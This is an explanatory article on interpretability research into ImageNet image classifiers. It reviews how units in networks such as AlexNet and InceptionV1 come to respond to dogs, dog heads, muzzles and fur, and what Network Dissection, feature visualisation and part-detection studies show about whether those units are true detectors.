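# Dog-recognising neurons in image classifiers: part detectors, simple cues and the evidence for each

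## What a dog-recognising neuron is and how it is found

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one category from a fixed list. During the 2010s the leading classifiers were convolutional neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings come from training on labelled photographs rather than from a programmer. Such a network contains thousands of small pattern detectors, called neurons or units, and some of them give their highest outputs on dogs or parts of dogs. These units have become a test case for whether a network recognises an object by parts that a person could name, such as ears and snouts, or by any cues that happen to accompany the object, such as the texture of fur.

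The photographs usually come from ImageNet. The full collection has about 14 million images, but a network "trained on ImageNet" has normally seen only the 2012 contest set, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). That set has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training photographs, each with one label (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). Around 120 of the classes are dog breeds. The label names only the class and doesn't mark where the ears or eyes are, so if a network develops something like an ear detector, it does so as a by-product of learning to tell the classes apart.

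Three networks recur in this research. AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, won the ImageNet contest in 2012. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes VGG, from 2014, as a stack of small 3×3 filters in 16 to 19 layers. Google's InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, beat VGG to first place that year. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) reports that it has 22 layers and a twelfth of AlexNet's parameters. All three are outdated as classifiers, but they still matter here because researchers have examined them unit by unit.

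### From pixels to a class

Take a photograph of a beagle sitting on a lawn, cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, and feed it to InceptionV1. What enters the network is a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer holds 64 filters, and each filter is a block of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights. The network lays a filter over one patch of the photograph, multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces any negative total with zero:

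activation at position p = max(0, b + Σ wᵢ · xᵢ(p))

Here the xᵢ(p) are the pixel values in the patch at p, the wᵢ are the filter's weights and b is its constant. A high activation means that the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. The filter then moves two pixels along and repeats the sum with the same weights. Sweeping the whole image produces a 112 by 112 grid of activations for each of the 64 filters.

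Researchers use "neuron", "unit", "filter" and "channel" almost interchangeably for one such set of weights and the grid it produces. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, distinguish a neuron (one position) from a channel (the whole grid), but the difference matters little here. Because the weights are the same at every position, a unit that responds to a beagle's ear in the top left of an image will respond to much the same ear in the bottom right.

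Later layers apply the same operation to the grids from the layers below instead of to pixels. Pooling steps in between shrink the grid by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, while the number of units grows in later layers. In Szegedy and colleagues' layer table, the layer now known as mixed3b has 480 units on a 28×28 grid, mixed4e has 832 units on a 14×14 grid, and the last convolutional layer has 1,024 units on a 7×7 grid.

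In the beagle image, early units respond to edges, such as the outline of the head against the grass. According to Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), later units respond to textures and simple three-dimensional shapes, and still later ones to ears, snouts, heads and legs. At the top, the network averages each of the 1,024 grids into a single number. A final layer combines these numbers into 1,000 scores, using a separate set of weights for each class, and a softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. In Google's example, a strong response to a floppy ear raises the probabilities of "beagle" and "Labrador retriever".

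How much of the beagle can a unit "see"? The patch of the photograph that can affect a unit at one position is its receptive field, and its width follows from the filter sizes. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the formula

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · (s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁)

where kₗ is the width of the filter in layer l and each s is the step by which an earlier layer's filter moves. For InceptionV1 this gives 7 pixels at the first layer, 91 at mixed3b (through its widest filters) and 235 at mixed4b, which is already wider than the photograph. On paper, then, the lawn can influence any unit from the middle of the network upwards.

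In practice, a unit's receptive field is much smaller than its theoretical one. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured it in AlexNet in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They took the images that activated a unit most, made about 5,000 copies of each with a small patch covered in a different place, and recorded how much the activation changed. In the last pooling layer, the theoretical field is 195 pixels across, but the measured one averaged about 70. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) explains that influence within the field falls off from the centre roughly along a bell curve, so the outer pixels have little effect on the activation. In many photographs, 70 pixels is closer to the size of a dog's head than of a whole dog, which makes it plausible that late units respond to parts.

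### Three ways of learning what a unit responds to

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large set of photographs through the network, rank them by the unit's activation and inspect the top of the list. These top photographs are called the unit's dataset examples. Zhou and colleagues measured how consistent a unit's top examples were by showing paid workers the 60 image segments that activated it most. The workers named the common theme, marked the segments that did not fit, and classified the theme as a colour, a texture, a surface, an object part, an object or a scene. The share of segments that fit the theme is the unit's precision. Around 60% of units in each layer had a precision above 75%. For the other 40% or so, the workers found no theme that fit the segments so consistently.

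Dataset examples are real photographs, so they show what a unit responds to in normal use, and they can reveal a second kind of stimulus that nobody expected. Their weakness is that features in photographs often appear together. If the top 60 images are all beagles, the unit may be responding to the eyes, the ears, the short fur or even the collar. Cropping each image to the receptive field helps somewhat, but a crop that includes an ear also includes the fur on it.

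Feature visualisation addresses this weakness by synthesising an image instead of searching for one. It starts from random noise, computes which small change to each pixel would raise the unit's activation, makes those changes and repeats. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps. Without further constraints, the procedure tends to produce a noisy pattern that activates the unit strongly but resembles nothing recognisable. The usual remedy is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes build up. Everything in the finished image is there because it raised the activation or because the remedy favoured it, so the method provides causal evidence that a collection of photographs does not.

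Optimisation produces one extreme image, which can mislead about how a unit responds to less extreme ones. For example, the synthesised image for unit 143 of mixed4a shows two eyes under downward curves, which suggests that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then ran the optimisation again with an added term that forced several images to differ from one another, and some of the new images had no eyes. The unit responds mostly to fur texture. Its dataset examples support this, and include a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses the two methods together, with synthesised images to show what causes a unit to activate and photographs to check how it behaves in practice.

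Both methods end with a person looking at pictures and choosing a word, a judgement that the third method replaces with a score. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled a set of images in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials and labelled textures, scenes and colours, covering 1,197 concepts in all. For each unit, they found the activation level it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. They then enlarged the unit's grid of activations to the size of each image, kept the regions above that level and compared them with the outlines for every concept.

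The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a unit's region covers 60 squares of a grid, the outlined dog head covers 80, and 40 squares belong to both. The total area is 60 + 80 − 40 = 100 squares, so the IoU is 0.40. IoU ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Bau and colleagues add up the shared and total areas over the images before dividing, and count a unit as a detector for a concept if the result exceeds 0.04.

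This threshold is low. If a unit fires only on noses, and a nose takes up 5% of the outlined head, the unit scores 0.05 against "head" and passes as a head detector unless the label set contains a better match. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained. Bau and colleagues had already reported that other thresholds leave the ranking of networks unchanged, which is a fair defence of comparisons between networks but not of the label on any particular unit. In their test on AlexNet, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% for labels written by people. The method can also miss a unit that tracks a definite pattern if nobody has outlined that pattern.

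Average precision, or AP, is another score that researchers use when they treat a unit as a detector. It combines recall, the share of the true instances that the detector finds, with precision, the share of its detections that are right. The simplest way to compute AP is to rank the candidate regions by activation, note the precision at each rank where a true instance appears, and average over all the true instances. If there are three dog heads to find and the unit ranks the regions head, head, wheel, head, grass, the precisions at the three heads are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. Their average is 0.92, or 92 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. If the unit had ranked the wheel and the grass first, the precisions would be 1/3, 2/4 and 3/5, for an AP of 48. A head that the unit misses counts as zero, so a unit that fires on only a few of the dog heads gets a low AP even if it never fires on anything else.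 A low AP therefore doesn't by itself show that no part detector exists.

None of these methods, on its own, reveals whether the rest of the network makes any use of the unit.

### Two meanings of "distributed"

Writers often say that a network's code for dogs is distributed, but they can mean quite different things by "distributed". Zhou and colleagues use the phrase "distributed code" for objects described by parts, where different objects can share the same parts. In that sense, the code for a beagle is distributed over an ear unit, a snout unit and a fur unit. Each unit has a single meaning, and a researcher could interpret them one by one.

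The word can also describe one feature that is spread over several units, each of which also responds to other things. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a unit in mixed4c that responds to cars, with windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car signal is spread over several units that respond mainly to dogs, and no unit is as specific to cars. They call this arrangement superposition. A researcher who labels one of those units "dog" from its top photographs has described the photographs correctly but missed the part of the car signal that the unit also carries.

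Both kinds of distribution can occur in one network, even in one layer. Labelling single units is a sensible way to study the beagle, which is made of parts, but a poor way to study the car, which is spread across units.

### The disagreement

Olah and colleagues write in *Zoom In* that researchers disagree about whether meaningful neurons exist at all. Many treat them as "an almost trivial fact", and deep learning is usually described as detecting a hierarchy of features, from edges up to objects. Others are deeply sceptical. Sceptics have argued that networks rely mainly or only on texture, on local structure or on patterns too faint for people to perceive, that interpretable neurons matter less than uninterpretable ones, and that some neurons that looked interpretable were misread. *Zoom In* cites Geirhos and colleagues on texture bias, Brendel and Bethge on classification from small patches,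 and Morcos and colleagues on the importance of single units, among others. Based on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, Olah and colleagues believe that meaningful features exist, though they call their claims speculative and grant that many of the sceptical papers are more nuanced than their reputation suggests.

They also note that people on both sides lack words for the difference between "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" and "an object detector". This problem is acute for dogs because a fur unit helps pick out dogs, and its top photographs may look much like those of a real dog-head unit, as unit 143 shows.

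Part of the disagreement comes from confusing three questions: how many units are devoted to dogs, what those units respond to (heads, eyes, fur or several unrelated things), and whether the classification depends on them. The answer to the first depends on the rule for counting, such as an IoU above 0.04 or 75% agreement among workers. A unit could detect dog heads perfectly while later layers gave it almost no weight, and a unit that nobody can name could be decisive for "beagle". *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) measured the match with a concept and the importance to a class separately, in a network that classifies scenes. The units that mattered to the most classes also tended to match concepts more closely. This gives some support to the view that individual neurons are meaningful, but the finding is about scenes such as kitchens and airports,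 and dog breeds would need their own evidence.

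## How many neurons go to dogs, and why

Dogs make up about 12% of the classes in the ImageNet contest. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the organisers drew the first list of classes at random in 2010, then removed the more obscure ones by hand. For 2012 the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test whether a classifier could tell very similar things apart. That brought the total to 120 breeds, so about 30 must have been on the list already. The list then stayed the same through 2014.

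Some counts give 118 instead, probably because they treat wild dogs differently. The class list also includes the dingo, the dhole and the African hunting dog, which aren't breeds. The domestic dog classes are breeds of a single species, although *Zoom In* mentions "a hundred different species" of dog and Russakovsky and colleagues also write "species" at one point.

Dogs' share of the photographs is similar to their share of the classes. Each class has between 732 and 1,300 training images, so the 120 breeds account for between 88,000 and 156,000 of the 1.28 million photographs, or 7% to 12%.

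Breeds are also unusually hard to tell apart. The 2012 contest included a side task on the 120 breeds alone, and Göring, Freytag and colleagues (2013) describe their entry in *Fine-grained Categorization*. They note that the various huskies look almost the same, while Great Danes differ widely in colour. Their system used hand-designed measures of shape, colour and texture, plus a crude head detector that looked for two eyes and a nose as three circles forming a triangle. The detector failed on dark fur and on dogs not facing the camera, but they say it improved results considerably. The whole system scored only 24.6 out of 100 in mean average precision on the test images.

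InceptionV1 does much better on such distinctions than most people would. Russakovsky and colleagues compared its mistakes with those of a trained human annotator on 1,500 test images. Confusions between similar animals, such as two kinds of dog, monkey, snake or bird, caused 37% of the annotator's errors but only 7% of the network's. The network must therefore compute something that distinguishes breeds, with a limited number of units.

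### Fifteen units out of 256

In 2014, Zhou and colleagues counted the dog detectors among the 256 units in the last pooling layer of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet. Workers named the top 60 image segments for each unit. Judging by these names, 15 units detected dogs, and several more detected parts of dogs, such as bodies and legs.

Fifteen out of 256 units is 5.9%, about half of the dogs' share of the classes. The two shares don't have to match, because classes can share units in the layers before the final scores, and one dog unit can serve all 120 breeds. A unit for fur or eyes also helps with cats and bears, so workers may have given it a name without "dog" in it. The 256 also include units without a clear theme, roughly 40% of the layer. If all 15 dog units were among the 154 or so that passed the 75% agreement mark, they make up nearly a tenth of the units that people could name.

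The same architecture develops different units when it is trained on scenes. Zhou and colleagues also examined an AlexNet trained on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms and streets. In its last pooling layer, 15 units detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps. Each lamp unit responded most to a particular type of lamp, and the people units differed in the size or activity of the people they detected.

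Buildings may have 15 units because they appear in many photographs or because they help to tell one scene from another. A common object isn't always useful in this way. A wall, for instance, appears in nearly every indoor photograph, so it does little to identify the room. Zhou and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations using a set of scenes in which people had outlined every object. They counted how often each object appeared and the number of scene categories for which it was the most informative object. The number of units per object correlated more strongly with this measure of usefulness (0.84) than with frequency (0.54).

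These correlations apply only to the scene network. Dogs are both frequent and useful in ImageNet, so the count of 15 can't show whether frequency or usefulness matters more.

### What automatic labelling can and can't count

Asking people to name every unit is impractical in networks with many thousands of units, so Network Dissection uses images with outlined concepts instead. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) applied it to five architectures in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. The method names a unit after the concept that overlaps most with its top 0.5% of activations, provided that the intersection over union (IoU) is above 0.04.

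The 0.5% cut-off makes it hard for units to score highly on concepts that cover a large area. If dogs fill 2% of the labelled area, a unit that fires only on dogs still marks only about 0.5% of the area. It therefore covers about a quarter of the dog pixels, and its IoU can't go much above 0.25. The threshold of 0.04 is still low, but it is less lenient than it seems when compared with a maximum IoU of 1.

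The count can also miss units that respond to a single breed, because the outlined images come from general collections in which a beagle and a poodle are both just "dog". If a unit responded perfectly to one breed, and that breed made up a twentieth of the dog area, its IoU with "dog" would be at most 0.05. A slightly less accurate unit would not be counted. Zhou, Bau and colleagues acknowledge this bias in general terms, with the example of a unit that detects only the legs of wooden stools and scores poorly against "chair".

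The main measure used by Zhou, Bau and colleagues also doesn't show the number of dog units. They compare networks by counting the different concepts a layer covers, so 15 dog units would count once. Networks trained on scenes score higher than ImageNet networks on this measure. The researchers attribute this to the many objects in a scene, but some of the gap could come from ImageNet networks having several units for the same few animals.

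### Retraining a network on different images

The same paper contains the most direct evidence that the training task determines how many units recognise dogs. Zhou, Bau and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued its training on Places365, which has 1.6 million photographs in 365 scene classes. They also trained a network on scenes first and then on ImageNet. They used Network Dissection to track the 256 units of the last convolutional layer throughout.

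When a network trained on ImageNet was retrained on scenes, unit 15 changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. Units 136 and 144 also started as dog detectors, and became detectors of horses and cows respectively. Such detectors are useful for recognising scene categories that contain those animals, such as pasture and corral. When the retraining went from scenes to ImageNet, several units became dog detectors. One of them, unit 132, changed from detecting hair to detecting dogs early in the retraining.

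The architecture was the same throughout, and each network began its second training with the weights from its first, so the change in the units must come from the new images and labels. Moving to scenes makes dogs rarer and also removes the need to distinguish between breeds, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects. To find out which matters more, one could keep all the ImageNet photographs and merge the 120 breed labels into a single "dog" class.

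Many units didn't change at all. In the move to scenes, 139 of the 256 units (54%) kept their concept, and in the move to ImageNet 135 did (53%). Zhou, Bau and colleagues sorted the 117 units that changed during the move to scenes by what the old and new concepts had in common:

| What the old and new concepts shared | Units |
|---|---|
| Similar shape | 47 |
| Similar texture | 31 |
| Similar colour | 18 |
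| Similar type of object | 13 |
| No clear pattern | 8 |

So 96 of the 117 moved to something similar in shape, texture or colour. For example, unit 15's best label changed to "white" and "crystalline" before settling on "waterfall". A white dog and a waterfall share little except pale, streaky texture, so the unit may never have responded to much more than that. The retraining experiment is therefore good evidence that the training task shapes what units respond to, but weaker evidence that a unit labelled "dog" recognises dogs rather than simpler cues.

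Other training tasks also influence which detectors a network develops. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found that a network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs developed almost no colour detectors, since its input contained no colour.

### Fur detectors and DeepDream

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues write that InceptionV1 has a "large number" of neurons for dog-related features, including heads, but they give no count. They find the large number unsurprising because the network has to tell so many dogs apart.

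The dogs in the training data influence even the network's early layers. The first five layers contain 1,056 units, and the last of these layers, mixed3b, already includes detectors for eyes, crude detectors for very small heads, and oriented fur detectors. The fur detectors respond to places where fur parts, like a parting in a person's hair, by combining simpler mixed3a units that detect fur running in different directions. The researchers who sorted these layers by hand think this arrangement is probably quite specific to ImageNet's focus on dogs.

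Olah and colleagues found that a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, seem to form in several architectures and in networks trained on scenes. Detecting curves helps with nearly any task involving photographs, but a detector for parted fur is useful only if there are many furry animals to classify. Checking whether networks trained on scenes lack fur detectors would test this explanation.

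Many people first saw the effect in 2015 through DeepDream, a Google program that repeatedly changes a photograph to strengthen whatever a chosen layer already responds to. In the altered photographs, clouds and trees had eyes and snouts, and many of the faces were recognisably those of dogs. This is probably because a layer with many dog units has many weak dog-like responses to almost any image, which the program amplifies. That explanation is inferred from the counts. The pictures can't be used to estimate how many dog units there are, because a few easily excited units could produce the same result as many ordinary ones.

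### Why dogs would get units of their own

A network with more useful features than units has to decide, in effect, which features get a unit to themselves. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out the best allocation mathematically in a simple model. They define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself, where a layer has as many dimensions as units. If Wᵢ is the list of weights that connects feature i to the units, its capacity is

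Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The numerator depends on how strongly the layer represents feature i. The denominator sums over all the features, including i itself, and grows when other features use the same combination of units. Cᵢ therefore lies between 0 and 1, and the features' capacities add up to at most the number of units.

In a layer with ten units and ten dog features, each feature can have a unit of its own. Every feature then has a capacity of 1, and the layer is full. If a car feature of the same strength is added and spread evenly over the ten units, its squared overlap with each dog feature is 1/10. Each dog feature's capacity falls to 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91, and the car feature gets 1/(1 + 10 × 0.1) = 0.5. The car feature gains half a dimension, while each dog feature loses less than a tenth of one. Something like this may be happening in InceptionV1, where Olah and colleagues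 found a car feature spread over units that respond mainly to dogs.

Whether such sharing helps depends on how much each feature reduces the network's errors. Scherlis and colleagues show that, at the optimum, a little extra capacity would reduce the error by the same amount for every feature that shares. Otherwise, the network could lower its error by moving capacity from one feature to another. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity would still reduce the error by more than this common amount when the feature's capacity reaches 1. The network ignores a feature if even the first bit of capacity would reduce the error by less than the common amount.

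They then solve a specific case, a small network that has to add up the squares of its inputs, with a different importance vᵢ for each. The result is

Cᵢ = (k − 1)/(k − 3) · vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3), limited to the range from 0 to 1

Here λ is a cut-off that depends on how scarce the units are, and k measures how sparse the features are. k is high when a feature is usually absent but occasionally strong. With k = 11, a feature gets a full dimension if its importance is at least λ, and nothing if its importance is below a fifth of λ. A feature with an importance of 0.6λ gets 1.25 × 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.5 of a dimension. If k is 3 or less, sharing dimensions never helps, so each feature gets either a full dimension or none.

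The theory's predictions for ImageNet roughly match what Zhou and colleagues and Olah and colleagues observed. Dog features affect the error on up to an eighth of the training images, and breeds are hard to tell apart without them, so these features should be likely to get their own units. Features that matter for only a few classes should share units. A recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), similarly concludes that rare features are natural candidates for sharing, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

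The model differs greatly from an image classifier, though. Scherlis and colleagues assume that features occur independently of each other, while a beagle's ears, snout and fur nearly always appear together. They also take the list of features as given, and nobody knows that list for a real network. One result from Zhou, Bau and colleagues fits the idea of scarce capacity. They removed AlexNet's final fully connected layers and widened its last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units. Trained on scenes, this network matched many more different concepts, although its accuracy barely changed. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. Either the network had run out of concepts that helped with the task, or something other than the number of units limited how many it learned.

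### Are they detectors at all?

All of these counts of "dog detectors" are based on a small part of each unit's behaviour, either its top 60 images or its top 0.5% of activations. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) instead recorded how units in AlexNet's last three hidden layers responded to all 721,536 ImageNet training photographs that the network classified correctly.

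Their main example is a unit in the first layer after the convolutions. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show Monarch butterflies, a precision of 98%, which makes it a Monarch detector by the 2014 standard. But the set contains 1,241 Monarchs, so these 59 are only 5% of them, and another 72 don't activate the unit at all. Lowering the threshold finds more Monarchs but also includes many more images of other things. Gale and colleagues report that, at the threshold that best balances hits and false alarms, over 99% of the images above the threshold are not Monarchs.

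In each of three networks, Gale and colleagues also tested the highest-scoring unit that Network Dissection had labelled as a bus detector. None reached 75% precision, and for at least one unit, none of the top 60 images showed a bus. The researchers conclude that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

Part of this result comes from how rare each class is. Monarchs make up 0.17% of the photographs. A unit that responded to 90% of Monarchs and only 10% of everything else would produce about 1,100 hits and 72,000 false alarms. More than 98% of its detections would be wrong, even though it would be very useful to later layers in combination with other units. The low share of Monarchs above the threshold is therefore a weaker objection than the 5% recall.

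Gale and colleagues' scores for AlexNet's units would understate how well a unit detects dogs in general, because they are based on ImageNet's classes, and ImageNet has no class called "dog". If a unit responded equally to all 120 breeds and to nothing else, its top 60 images would include only a few of any one breed. Its precision for that breed would be a few per cent, while a worker looking at the same images would write "dog" and mark every one of them as fitting. A part detector should also have low recall, since a unit for dogs' faces should not respond when the dog has its back to the camera.

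One of their examples shows how far the measures can diverge. People who were shown synthesised images for unit 183 of AlexNet's last convolutional layer all agreed that the images showed an object, and the label was "dogs". The photograph that activated the unit most was of a flat-coated retriever. But the class with the highest average activation was "monitor". The unit therefore responds to something in pictures of screens, which would be hard to guess from its most dog-like images. It may still respond more strongly to dogs than to screens overall, because a measure based on single breeds would miss a general response to dogs.

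Gale and colleagues accept that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is "a terminological point", and that their Monarch unit responds to features more common in Monarchs than in other classes. Such a unit can still contribute to the network's decisions. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* reports the effect of removing units one at a time from a VGG network trained on scenes. The four units whose removal most damaged the recognition of ski resorts all matched things prominent at ski resorts.

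A fairer test for dogs would pool the 120 breeds and measure how many dogs each unit detects and how often it responds to anything else. Rarity would matter much less, because a unit with the same 90% and 10% rates would be right more than half the time if 12% of the images were dogs. The count of 15 covers units whose strongest responses are to dogs, but it doesn't show which images produce moderate or weak responses in those units.

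## Whether the units detect heads, eyes and whiskers

To determine which part of a dog a unit responds to, researchers need photographs in which someone has marked where each part is, because the photographs that activate the unit most strongly aren't enough on their own. Some of the first people to match units with marked parts wanted to tell similar birds apart, and hoped that a network trained on ImageNet already contained part detectors they could use.

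### Borrowing units as part detectors

In *Part Detector Discovery in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Simon, Rodner and Denzler (2014) used an ImageNet network similar to AlexNet and a set of bird photographs with marked parts. For each unit, they calculated how much each pixel of a photograph influenced the unit's total output. They took the centre of the most prominent cluster of influential pixels as the unit's location in that photograph. For each part of a bird, they then chose the unit whose locations came closest to the marked ones:

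chosen unit = the k that minimises Σᵢ ‖μᵢ(k) − zᵢ‖²

Here μᵢ(k) is the location of unit k in photograph i, and zᵢ is the marked position of the part.

This rule always picks a unit, even if none is a good detector. It also favours units that fire near the part, whatever they respond to. A unit that responded to any small dark circle would fire close to the marked head in many bird photographs, because the eye is there. Simon and colleagues note that parts and units needn't match one to one, since nobody trained the network on parts.

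A year later, Simon and Rodner (2015), in *Neural Activation Constellations*, managed without the marked parts. They looked for units whose locations kept a steady arrangement from one photograph to the next, each at roughly the same offset from a common centre point. This discards units that respond to leaves or other background, which can turn up anywhere in the picture. They then classified the photographs from the patches around the chosen locations, and reported state-of-the-art results on Stanford Dogs, a collection of dog breeds. (Its photographs come from ImageNet, so the borrowed network may have seen many of them in training.)

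They also show a unit in the last convolutional layer with high activations on the heads of both birds and dogs, as expected if the network had learned "head" as a part that different animals share. But the evidence for this unit is a pair of example photographs. The success on dog breeds shows only that the chosen patches were useful and stayed in place, which is possible without the patches matching any part that a person would name.

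### A test with outlined parts

In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) tested the assumption behind this work. They used PASCAL-Part, a set of photographs in which people have outlined the parts of common objects. After merging near-duplicates such as front and back wheels, they had 123 parts from 16 kinds of object. A later version of the paper drops parts averaging 15 pixels or less across, which leaves 105. The full list includes ten dog parts: head, eye, ear, nose, muzzle, neck, torso, leg, paw and tail.

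Their main network was an AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned to detect the PASCAL objects. They treated each of its filters as a possible detector of each part, such as a dog's muzzle.

They first cropped every photograph to the dog, with a little background around it, and stretched the crop to a fixed size. They then ran the crop through the network and counted every local peak in the filter's grid of activations as a detection, however low it was, with the activation as its score. Each peak's region is its receptive field, which is always square and in late layers covers most of the dog. A muzzle is much smaller than that, so the raw region would nearly always count as a miss.

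To correct for this, they fitted a formula that shifts and resizes the region, with a separate fit for each combination of filter and part. Its inputs are eleven numbers, namely the two coordinates of the peak and the nine activations in the 3 × 3 block around it. Its outputs are the centre, width and height of a box. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with the weights w chosen to minimise

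Σₖ aₖ · (tₖ − w · γₖ)²

where γₖ holds the eleven inputs for peak k, tₖ is the correct value of the output, and aₖ is the activation, so that strong peaks count for more. The reasoning is that a filter which always fires at the same offset from the muzzle does carry information about where the muzzle is, even if the region it fires on is too big.

A corrected box was a hit if its IoU with an outlined muzzle was at least 0.4, and a false alarm otherwise. The average precision (AP) was computed from the ranked list of hits and false alarms. The correction raised the mean AP of the best filter for each part in the last convolutional layer from 7.7 to 22.7.

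One filter may not detect every kind of dog head, so they also pooled the detections of several filters. A layer with 256 filters has 2²⁵⁶ possible combinations, too many to try, so they searched with a genetic algorithm. It started with 200 random combinations of about five filters each and scored each by its AP. It then made new combinations by mixing the better ones and making random changes, and repeated this process for 100 generations.

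Almost every choice in this design favours the network. The filters only had to find muzzles on dogs, so firing on grass or a car didn't lower a muzzle filter's score. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also report the filters' scores on the training photographs, where the box corrections can fit quirks of those images. Failures in the test are therefore more informative than successes. A filter that can't locate eyes even with this much help is a poor eye detector, but one that does locate heads might still fire on many other things outside the crop.

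### Heads and muzzles pass, eyes fail

The researchers counted a part as having "emerged" if the best combination in the last convolutional layer scored above 30 AP, a threshold they describe as generous. By this standard, 34 of the 105 parts emerged. A looser test required only that the combination find more than half of a part's instances, with no penalty for false alarms, and 71 parts passed.

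Three of the ten dog parts reach 30 AP with the best combination of filters: heads (58.9), torsos (50.9) and muzzles (34.2). Legs score 15.2, ears 14.7, noses 10.1, necks 8.8, paws 6.6 and tails 3.9. Eyes score lowest, with 0.3 for the best single filter. The results for cats are similar, with 59.1 for heads, 20.3 for ears and 5.6 for eyes.

The extra training on PASCAL objects made little difference. An AlexNet trained only on ImageNet, and never on boxes drawn around dogs, scored 56.8 for dog heads, 50.6 for torsos, 35.5 for muzzles and 2.5 for eyes. Its average over all parts was 26.2, compared with 27.2 for the main network and 28.8 for VGG16, the 16-layer version of VGG. So the head and muzzle filters probably come from learning to classify ImageNet photographs. Fewer parts emerged in a network trained on scenes, which is consistent with the lack of dog units in such networks.

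Size explains much of the difference in AP between parts (the correlation is 0.7), partly because the same position error lowers the IoU more for a small part than for a large one. Suppose an eye is 12 pixels wide and 12 high, and the filter's box is the right size but 6 pixels too far to the left. The overlap is 72 square pixels and the combined area is 216, so the IoU is 0.33 and the detection counts as a false alarm. The same 6-pixel error on a head 90 pixels wide gives an IoU of 0.88. Errors of this size are expected because neighbouring positions in AlexNet's last convolutional layer are 16 pixels apart, although the 3 × 3 block helps the correction to estimate positions in between.

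Large parts can also pass the threshold without being detected. In the first layer of the main network, the best single filter for dog torsos scores 30.2, just above the threshold, although the filters in that layer respond to edges and colours and can't recognise a torso. With the box correction, they can pass by predicting the middle of the crop, which is usually torso in a photograph cropped to a dog. The best filter in any later layer reaches only 39.7, so the torso scores are weak evidence that the units detect parts.

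The results for heads and muzzles are stronger in this comparison. The best filter's score for dog heads rises from 17.9 in the first layer to 51.5 in the fourth, and for muzzles it rises from 2.4 to 27.3. Guessing a fixed position can't explain these increases, because every layer gets the same crops and the same kind of correction. The increases are the strongest evidence in the study that some late units respond to particular parts of a dog.

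### How many filters it takes to find a head

In the last layer of the main network, the best single filter for dog heads reaches an AP of 48.4, which is most of the 58.9 reached when nine other filters are added. For human heads, a single filter reaches 58.2, and the search found no combination that improved on it. Combining filters matters much more for cow heads, where using 34 filters raises the AP from 24.6 to 41.7.

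Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues think that different filters learn different appearances of the same part. To support this, they compared two ways of combining filters. Searching for a good combination gave a mean AP of 27.3, compared with 22.7 for the best filter alone. Pooling the same number of filters with the highest individual scores gave 22.1. The top filters mostly find the same easy instances, so pooling them mainly adds false positives. The search picked filters that find instances the others miss, and 57% of its choices weren't among the individual top scorers.

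So the detection of dog heads is spread over several filters, at least in the sense that one filter finds heads that another misses. A floppy-eared head in profile and a pointed-eared head from the front might well need different filters, though the study doesn't break its results down by breed or pose. The number of filters in a combination isn't necessarily the number the network needs, because the search doesn't penalise including filters that add nothing. In the second-to-last block of VGG16, for example, the chosen combination for dog heads has 19 filters but the same AP as the best filter alone, 51.7.

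The method can also miss some information that is spread across filters, because it treats each filter as a separate detector and pools the boxes. If a head were represented only by a combination of activations, such as filter A high and filter B low, pooling separate detections would not find it. Finding it would require a weighted sum of activations, in which a high value for B can cancel a false alarm from A. A low score therefore doesn't show that the layer as a whole lacks the information.

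The researchers conclude that the filters are "weak part detectors". For example, the combination for dog heads finds about 80% of the heads, but its AP is well below 80 because it also produces many boxes that don't match a head. Since the photographs are cropped to the dog, these false alarms must be on the animal or just beside it. Some may be on the chest or a paw, which would be a failure to recognise heads. Others may be on the head, correctly recognised, but with a box too loose to reach an IoU of 0.4.

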